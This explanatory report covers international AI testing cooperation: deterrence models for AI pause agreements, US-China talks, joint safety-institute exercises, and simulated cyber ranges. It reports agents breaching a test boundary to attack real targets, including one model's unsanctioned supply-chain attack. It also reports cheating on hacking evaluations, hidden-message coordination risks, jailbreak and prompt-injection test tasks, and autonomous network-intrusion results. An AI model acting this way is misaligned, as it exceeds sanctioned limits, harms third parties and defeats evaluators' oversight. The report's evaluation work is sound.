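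Such an agreement would hardly be voluntary for a country that needs the chips. The countries that control the chip supply would also have to honor it. If they refused chips to a rival regardless of what it did about safety, the rival would have no reason to seek certification. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on large amounts of computing power, and accepts that the plan would be much less useful if it didn't.

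### Two rival powers

In the example of ten states, a state that stays out saves money but gains no power over the others. Two rival powers face a greater risk, because either may pretend to cooperate while secretly building a decisive lead. Two recent models cover agreements to restrain AI development in that situation.

In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider adding a secure processor to AI chips. The processor could prove how someone had used the chips and might also block forbidden uses. In their model, each of two powers either keeps an agreement or secretly breaks it. If the other side discovers the breach, it abandons the agreement too, and a race follows.

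Aarne and Petrie set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Winning the race is worth $U(W)$. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability $P(\text{doom})$. The side that cheats first wins with probability $P(W \mid D)$ if there is no catastrophe. Cooperation is stable when cheating is worth less than cooperating:

$$U(W)\,\bigl(1-P(\text{doom})\bigr)\,P(W \mid D) < 1$$

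In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 0.1. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is above $1/(1.5 \times 0.9)$, or about 0.74. If the other side would discover the breach almost immediately, that chance is close to one half, and cheating is worth only about 0.675. Aarne and Petrie think hardware checks could plausibly detect a breach that quickly.

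The result depends heavily on how much each side wants to win. If winning is worth 2 and the risk stays the same, a 56% chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile. A high enough risk of catastrophe would deter even a power that was certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as $1/U(W)$, but their own condition implies $1 - 1/U(W)$. In their example, that is one third rather than two thirds.

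A power that is far ahead may refuse to sign. With an 80% chance of winning, it would value the race at 1.08 in the same example, slightly more than the 1 it would get by cooperating. Aarne and Petrie suggest the weaker side could offer concessions to make up the difference.

The paper also acknowledges that its model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which probably makes agreements look too stable. Most governments would rather lose a race than have AI destroy their country. If losing were worth 0.3, cheating would become worthwhile at a 68% chance of winning instead of 74%.

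Gan's model adds two decisions that matter in practice, whether to join and how much to spend on catching cheats. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind consider pausing development of more capable AI while continuing safety research. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, then each decides whether to pause or secretly continue development.

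Before any deduction for monitoring, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country secretly advances and its rival does not respond, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. Monitoring would uncover a secret programme $m$ times per month on average and reduce each country's payoff by $27m$. A discovery is useful only if it comes within a response window of $w$ months, while the other side still has time to react.

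A country that cheats goes undiscovered during the window with probability $e^{-mw}$. It then gets 3.2, but if its rival discovers the programme in time, the race resumes and it gets 1. To deter cheating, the agreement therefore needs

$$2.5 \ge 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1\,(1-e^{-mw}),$$

which means that $mw$ must be at least 0.383. Each country will also join only if the monitoring costs no more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race, so $m$ can be at most $1.5/27$, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

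At the start, the follower is six months behind the paused leader but would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. Deterrence at this stage requires only a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time.

However, both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The time it needs to catch up falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. At month 18.9 it drops below 6.89 months, the point at which the two countries will no longer pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. The leader has less time to respond, even if its lead looks as large as before.

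Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. Agreements are harder to sustain between closely matched rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original monitoring cost it could never be part of a stable agreement.

A higher risk of catastrophe can discourage cheating, but it can also make the threat to respond by racing less believable. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a higher risk makes cheating less attractive because a breach always leads to a race. Gan examines whether the other side would actually start that race. In a version where racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat is not believable. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes less dangerous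 and the threat becomes believable, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the countries' payoffs without evidence about what governments want. Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader, even briefly, is a great advantage. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first after it restarts. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if the follower could use its temporary lead.

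Gan's monitoring cost covers resources but not the harm from letting a rival inspect sensitive facilities. If that harm were set at 0.5 for each country, the response window would have to be at least 10.3 months, and the agreement would last less than six months instead of nearly nineteen. This is a strong argument for ways to check a rival's conduct without seeing its secrets, as the proposed chips are meant to do.

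Both models concern restraint on AI development, which is harder to agree on than sharing tests. A country may gain a decisive advantage by secretly training a more powerful AI model, but it gains much less by withholding a test result. Two rivals could therefore compare test methods even if neither trusted the other to pause development. The exchange might still reveal who was ahead, so they would probably start with general methods rather than results for their best AI models.

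### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Any information about common testing comes from officials' statements.

In May 2026, American and Chinese delegations in Beijing discussed ways to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that they planned a protocol on best practices. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed China's interest in the talks to America's lead in AI. Aarne and Petrie argue that such a lead gives the weaker side more reason to negotiate and the stronger side less.

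Economic officials met in New York before the next summit and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Chinese President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published what they had agreed.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House version establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". "SI" is short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI". Both versions include a channel for incidents and another exchange of views in or by November. Neither commitment requires either country to test a model or share a result.

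The agreement to have a channel left practical details to settle. A week later, the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as an incident, or one might not report an event that the other expected to hear about. Thurnherr recommends sharing incident definitions by default, although that advice concerns a network made up largely of allies.

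In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected its coming talks with China to lead to an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Even if the exchange happens, each country could describe its methods while testing only its own models.

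Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers how armies use AI, so it would not require shared testing. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions would still allow the two countries to exchange test methods, but they make a wider agreement with binding rules unlikely for now.

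Trade disputes could also interrupt the talks. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) quotes analysts who counted new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship. The restrictions may slow China's progress, which in Gan's model would give the United States more time to respond to a secret programme. But if China sees them as permanent, they make it less willing to cooperate.

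Chinese companies have made safety promises separately from these talks. Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments, and then in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, which included red-teaming their models. Neither set of commitments gives a foreign institute the right to examine a model before release. But once a company such as DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, foreign institutes can test that model without the company's permission.

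## How tests are made comparable across countries

Institutes that test the same published model may get different scores, because a score also depends on the tester's choices.

### How one model gets several scores

An evaluator's choices can change a model's test results. The evaluator chooses the wording and language of the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. It also decides which tools the model may use, such as a program that runs code, and how many attempts the model gets at each task. Each attempt has a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The evaluator also chooses whether a person or a program scores the answers. Faulty software can change the results too.

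Suppose a test has 100 tasks. A model always solves 40 of them and never solves another 30. On each of the remaining 30, it has a one in five chance of success per attempt. Four institutes could report four different scores:

| What the institute reports | Score |
|---|---|
| Average success rate per attempt | 46% |
| Share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts | 67% |
| Average success rate, when a missing file makes 10 of the easy tasks impossible | 36% |
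| Average success rate, after leaving out those 10 tasks | 40% |

The 67% is high because the model has a 20% chance of solving each uncertain task on a single attempt, and so an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). The 67% score is the better guide to what a patient hacker could do with the model, while the average is closer to what an ordinary user would see. Leaving out the broken tasks doesn't restore the original 46%, because the model could have solved all of them.

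### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran into these problems when they tested Llama 3.1 405B before the International Network's first meeting. They used three public benchmarks, although they knew at least two were probably too easy for leading models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) states that the aim was to compare procedures.

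The institutes worked with two free software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Both send test questions to a model, record its answers and calculate scores. An institute that uses one of them writes less code, so it has fewer chances to make mistakes.

One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute recorded a score of 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. Their experts, who met weekly, compared code and transcripts and traced the differences in scores to how each institute's program extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit each set on the length of its reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

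On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, the institutes differed on purpose:

| Institute | Prompt | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

The British score measures how the model handles a plain request, while the American score measures what it can do after someone has spent time improving the prompt, so debugging could not close the gap between them. The institutes discussed reporting a range of scores and registering their plans before testing, which would at least make such choices visible.

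The American institute also tested the model's knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were in English for every language tested, so part of the gap may have come from the test.

### Ten languages

A larger exercise followed in February 2025, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The exercise examined whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe how nine Network members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights are public.

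The test had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes translated them from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though they translated only part of the set for some languages. Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot, and people at the participating institutes judged the answers in their own languages.

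On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, by up to about 10 to 15 points. The exception was privacy, where English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

A separate AI model also judged every answer, since human judges are slow and expensive. It disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In the most common disagreement, the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the AI judge accepted the answer. Errors this common could create or hide a 10-point gap between languages.

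Translation caused a subtler problem. Even when institutes agree on the words of a prompt, the right answer may depend on local law. One prompt tested whether the models would help to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that refused the request would have been wrong there.

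### Agents that use tools

The next exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The Network published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, again using Moonshot. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. This part added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The tools were simulated, so no agent could actually send money or post a password. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or requests that a careless agent could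 carry out unsafely.

One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. In the earlier exercise on conversation, the best scores reached about 99%, though the models and tasks were different. The new scores are imprecise because, with 156 tasks and one run, chance alone could move a pass rate of 46% by about 8 points either way.

An agent could have a low pass rate without behaving dangerously, because it also failed a task if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it could not operate the tools. Execution failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Translation sometimes broke the tools, for example when someone translated a name in the task but not in the tool's code. The less successful model's lower pass rate may therefore be partly due to weaker tool use rather than greater willingness to do harm.

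AI judges did worse than they had when judging conversations. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judges disagreed with humans about 23% and 28% of the time. They were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

The UK led the hacking tests, which used Inspect. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, and Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

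| Setting | What the institutes found |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Extra instructions on reasoning lowered Intercode scores by 1 to 6 points, but the overall effect was not significant |
| Tools | When a tool disappeared, the models usually found a workaround but used many more tokens |
| Token budget | Doubling it produced almost no extra successes |
| Number of attempts | Each model had mixed results on about half of the Intercode tasks; going from five attempts to ten added little certainty |
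| Temperature, which controls the randomness of answers | Model E's Intercode scores fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings, while Model F's changed little |

UK AISI's summary says that temperature affected Model F rather than Model E, apparently because someone swapped the labels.

The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 10.5% of attempts on Cybench and 67.5% on Intercode, so a claim that a model "solves most hacking tasks" means little without the name of the benchmark.

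The finding about token budgets may not apply to stronger models. Model E used up its budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, often while repeating a plan that had already failed. A stronger model might use the extra tokens well, and UK AISI warns that a low limit could then lead testers to underestimate its abilities.

Software faults were common. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, so the institutes could not attribute the failures to the faults alone. But the comparison between the two models partly measured how well each could work around the faults.

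### Who took part

The United States helped to lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise. The listed participants are Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The Australian government gives the same list, including in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries, but that may be the size of the whole Network.

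The agent exercise still included American work, because its hacking tests used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written. Kenya, which has no leading AI developer, wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools to go with them. France contributed tasks from an existing benchmark, AgentDojo.

The United States also remained a member of the Network, and CAISI hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government with those aims can want common test methods without wanting to pool its findings.

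The Network has apparently not run a fourth joint test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the members' July 2026 meeting in Seoul, describes written guidance and essays but no new joint tests.

### From San Diego to written guidance

In San Diego, the members agreed on principles, most of which address problems that had come up in the exercises. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, check transcripts for faults, and report enough detail for others to repeat the work. They should choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should also consider different languages and cultures, and write their main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.

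AISI reported that other questions remained open. Members had not settled whether each test needs a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability being tested could lead to harm. They also left open how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it, what to do first when money is short, and which details to keep secret. By the Seoul meeting, the Singaporean, French and Canadian institutes had each published an essay on one of these questions. The French institute advised testers with scarce resources to identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

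The Network completed its first guidance document in time for Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for evaluators outside the AI companies who run existing tests with automatic scoring. Its main steps are:

1. Decide why the evaluation is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose a benchmark that measures this, and check whether it is too easy or too hard and whether its answers could have leaked into training data.
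3. Design the procedure. Score every model in the same way, but allow different prompts if the aim is to find the best that each model can do.
4. Adjust the prompts and settings on one set of questions, and report results from another set that played no part in the adjustments.
5. Label each version of the code, start with small trial runs, and keep complete logs with the model version and all settings.
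6. Look for faults, for cheating such as searching for answers online, and for signs that the model has recognised the test.

The third step deals with the SQuAD2.0 disagreement. The British and American scores do not conflict if each institute explains which question it was asking.

The fourth step prevents an evaluator from tuning a prompt to particular questions and then presenting the result as general ability. But it leaves small tests with few questions for the final score. The Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the final result. On Cybench, that would leave between 8 and 12 tasks, each worth around 10 percentage points. Evaluators with small benchmarks will have to choose between an inflated score and a very imprecise one.

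The Network's document builds on a draft from CAISI, NIST AI 800-2, and repeatedly refers readers to it for more detail. CAISI released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Both documents are voluntary and give similar advice on objectives and procedure. CAISI's draft is for a wider audience, including developers and organisations that use AI. It also has a section on analysing and reporting results, while the Network's document doesn't cover how to interpret them.

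CAISI's draft also differs in covering agents, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded to it with findings on how reliable agents are. The Network says that many of its practices also suit agents but leaves the special problems of testing them to other publications. Its members plan to work on agents next. The Network also excludes some of the tests that matter most for judging danger: tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves a person's ability to do something.

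CAISI, which NIST now calls CAISSI, has moved faster on uplift. It published a draft on 24 November 2026 and will take comments until 22 February (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The Network may well build on this draft too. The United States can therefore strongly influence common methods even when it stays out of the joint tests.

### What members shared and who keeps tests up to date

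The joint exercises are good evidence that institutes will cooperate on methods without a legal duty to do so. The institutes gave staff time, translations and code, and Singapore let the others examine a result that turned out to be wrong. All of them gained from finding the cause of the error, and no government had to reveal anything about a secret model.

The institutes could share results more easily because Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were already public. The agent exercise included a model with secret weights, but the institutes identified it only by a letter. They also withheld the names from the scores of Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so no developer's model was publicly ranked last. These exercises don't show that an institute would tell nine others about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, and Thurnherr advises against sharing such findings.

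Shared methods can help even when models are secret. If the British and American institutes each test a different unreleased model with the same tasks, settings and scoring, they can compare the results later or share only a summary. This works only if the test is still difficult enough and its answers have not leaked.

Keeping a test in that condition takes ongoing work that few people have a reason to do. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Only one regularly updated his benchmark, and he estimated an expiry date for each set of questions he published. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

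They blamed the cost and the lack of reward. One developer had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether AI companies used it. He had meant to maintain it but lost the incentive when he heard nothing back.

The interviewees who worked in industry checked their companies' products with internal tests, red-teaming and records of how people used the products, rather than with published benchmarks. They changed these methods constantly, and companies rarely share such tests. If this pattern is common, the tests that everyone can use are going out of date while the best-maintained ones stay private. Interviews with five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts, cannot show how common it is, but Esposito and Zhang's model of underinvestment in shared tests predicts the same thing.

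Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information about which benchmarks people use and pass it on to the developers. A test developed in partnership with a government can also have a likely user from the start. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

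## Shared simulated environments for testing AI systems

When the International Network's members tested agents in 2025, faults in the simulated tools affected the scores. Laboratories that want comparable results therefore have to agree on the environment an agent acts in as well as the questions.

### How a simulated test works

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an agent that handles a company's bills will pay a forged invoice. It builds a mock company with a mailbox, a list of suppliers and a bank account holding pretend money. It tells the agent to pay this week's bills and allows actions such as reading mail, looking up a supplier, making a payment or asking a manager. After each action, the software returns a result, such as the text of an email, and the agent chooses its next action. The run ends when the agent reports that it has finished, when it reaches a limit on time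 or tokens, or when a supervisor stops it.

The software records every action and result. A program then scores the run by checking whether the agent paid the real invoices and left the forged one alone. Before the next run, the laboratory resets the mock company to its saved starting state so that the bills are unpaid again.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, describe such a test as a list of eight parts:

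$$S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)$$

$U$ is the system under test, $E$ is the environment, and $B$ is the boundary around them. $C$ covers the conditions the experimenter can vary, such as the wording of the forged invoice. $M$ is the monitoring, $I$ is the means of intervening, and $A$ is the evidence the laboratory keeps. $R$ is the remaining risk, including anything the test leaves out, such as a fraudster who telephones.

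The boundary between simulated environments and the real world sometimes fails. AISI disclosed that, during a routine hacking test in 2026, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software or services the target relies on).

Two laboratories can run the same test only if they use the same mock company and the same software to connect a model to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a harness. The harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model.

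| What the laboratories must agree on | What may happen if they don't |
|---|---|
| Starting files, accounts and software versions | One laboratory's mock company has a security flaw that the other's lacks |
| Tools, permissions and internet access | One agent can look up answers online |
| The harness | One agent loses track of earlier results because its harness cuts them off |
| Timing of events | A manager's reply arrives before the deadline in one laboratory and after it in the other |
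| Limits and the definition of success | One laboratory counts an attempted payment as a failure, the other only a completed one |
| What to record | Nobody can trace why the scores differ |
| What to reset | An agent's notes from one run help it in the next |

No common standard covers all of this, and the Network has not yet written guidance specifically for agents. Laboratories that share AISI's Inspect framework can still build quite different mock companies with it. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Romero, Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls reuse the main challenge of the year, because tests of agents have become so costly and complex. It describes one early step, a machine-readable format called Croissant tasks that separates the description of a problem from the code that solves it. The format's developers have applied it to a question-and-answer benchmark and to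 five research papers. Describing a whole company network this way would be much harder.

Institutes can avoid some of these problems by testing a model together. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

### AISI's simulated company networks

AISI calls its mock networks cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, divides an attack into 32 steps, so AISI can measure partial progress as well as completion. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the range in April 2026, averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

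The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. A newer version of Mythos Preview then also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

These early ranges had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, as AISI acknowledged. Their builders had also planted a route in them. AISI designed Zero Energy to test whether a model could find its own route through a network whose security design had been reviewed by experts, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

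Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research areas, with protections such as single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. A model starts with a connection to the network but no password. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the research area, and it gets no other instructions.

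| Range | Model | Complete successes | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
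| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, EconoTimes reported.

With so few runs, some of these differences may be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still get six or more of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. The gap on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors is far too large to be due to chance. But 12 successes in 12 runs don't establish a perfect success rate, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would also succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time.

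Headlines about Zero Energy mostly gave the time of the fastest run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), that run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

Because the cyber safeguards were off, the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. The lack of a team could matter a great deal in long attacks. If a team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder each hour, a run as short as the fastest one would escape notice 57% of the time, one as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run 20% of the time, and one as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run only 1% of the time.

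AISI also misconfigured the router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, as Zorz explains. The results therefore don't show that either model could have completed the attack from the intended starting point. But the error alone doesn't explain the successes, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network.

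The network was unrealistic in other ways. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. The company was small, had no real users and kept everything on its own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services.

Some of these simplifications probably made the attack harder than a real one, since many companies have old, forgotten systems that are easier to break into. AISI added that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results. According to Constantin, the findings led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience.

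### What others can contribute

An organization can help build an environment like Zero Energy without sharing a model or owning a leading one. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

Outsiders can also write scenarios. In November 2024, AISI offered bounties for new evaluations and for software that helps agents perform better. Industry experts, such as bank fraud investigators, can supply details that AI specialists would miss. Countries without a leading developer can also contribute, as Kenya did for the 2025 agent exercise.

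Incident data can make scenarios more realistic. A company that has suffered a break-in could report the order of events and the mistakes its staff made, but leave out names, addresses and customer records. These omissions may not hide its identity, because an unusual network can also reveal which company it is. Combining several incidents into one fictional case is safer but loses some realism.

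Contributors can also share tools. AISI has released Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did during a long run, and optstop, which ends a test once its estimate is precise enough. Both are open-source, so other laboratories can use them with their own private models.

Computing time is easy to donate but may not be what a project lacks. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000, very little compared with five months of expert work to build the network. Donated computing time would help more with tests that need thousands of runs, or with models that keep improving with more tokens. AISI has found that raising the limits on computing changes both an agent's measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve.

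A developer can also connect its agent to the environment through an API, without handing over the weights. But the developer's computers then receive the contents of the test, so the developer could study the scenario and train its next model on it. The host can reduce this risk by changing the details between tests, or by getting the developer to agree not to keep records of the test.

### Arenas for several organisations' agents

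Two agents that each behave well alone may behave badly together. Suppose two competing shops use agents that respond to each other's price increases with slightly larger ones. Each agent is only following the market, but together they could push prices up without limit. Testing either agent against a competitor whose prices don't respond to it would not reveal the problem.

In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings in which agents interact: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. In a shared environment, no organisation can fix every problem on its own, and the organisations' incentives may conflict. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may coordinate through hidden messages or interact too fast for people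 to intervene. They also identify the evaluation of groups of agents as a gap in current methods.

Their subject is the use of agents rather than a test arena, but developers could use an arena to rehearse the shared setting before any real money was at stake. Several developers would connect their agents remotely, and a neutral host would enforce the rules and keep the record. The host would need the power to stop a run and would have to decide how much each developer could see of its competitors' agents.

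Such tests would quickly become expensive. If five developers each supplied one agent and a scenario had three roles, there would be 125 possible line-ups. Running each ten times would take 1,250 runs, compared with 50 for testing the five agents alone. The host might run only a sample of line-ups and, when one failed, change one agent at a time. If the failure disappeared whenever a particular agent was replaced, that agent probably contributed to it, although the others might have too.

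Some platforms already bring many agents together. Romero and colleagues describe Emergence, a simulated world with more than 120 tools, lasting memory and a voting system. Agents are removed if they run out of energy or lose a vote, and many populations die out early, especially those based on xAI's Grok. Emergence also uses live weather, news and internet data, which makes it more realistic but a poor basis for a shared standard, because laboratories that run it on different days test their agents under different conditions. Using a saved copy of one day's data would solve this, at least until the data leaked or became outdated.

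### How simulations mislead

A simulation may leave out the thing that matters most in real use. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about real use should be no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. Suppose someone claims that a model could break into a well-defended company, and rates the evidence from 0 to 1. If the evidence rates 0.9 on working without help, 0.9 on handling unfamiliar security controls, and 0.2 on active defenders, the claim gets 0.2 rather than the average of 0.67.

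This rule stops strong evidence on one point from hiding a lack of evidence on another. On Zero Energy, the rule would support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can find its own way through a hardened network that nobody is defending, but not that the model could defeat a good security team. The rule's weakness is that people must still decide which evidence is necessary, and a developer and a regulator may disagree.

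Tasks can also leak into training data or become too familiar. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39% on a version that used security flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Harder tasks, rather than leaks, may explain part of the difference, but a reader who saw only the first score would still greatly overestimate how well the model handles new flaws.

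Agents may also pass a test in ways its designers did not intend. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In a simulated environment, it can be hard to say what counts as cheating. The models that benefited from Zero Energy's faulty router were not told to avoid it, and a real attacker would use such a mistake. Testers need to read the records and decide whether a shortcut would also exist outside the simulation.

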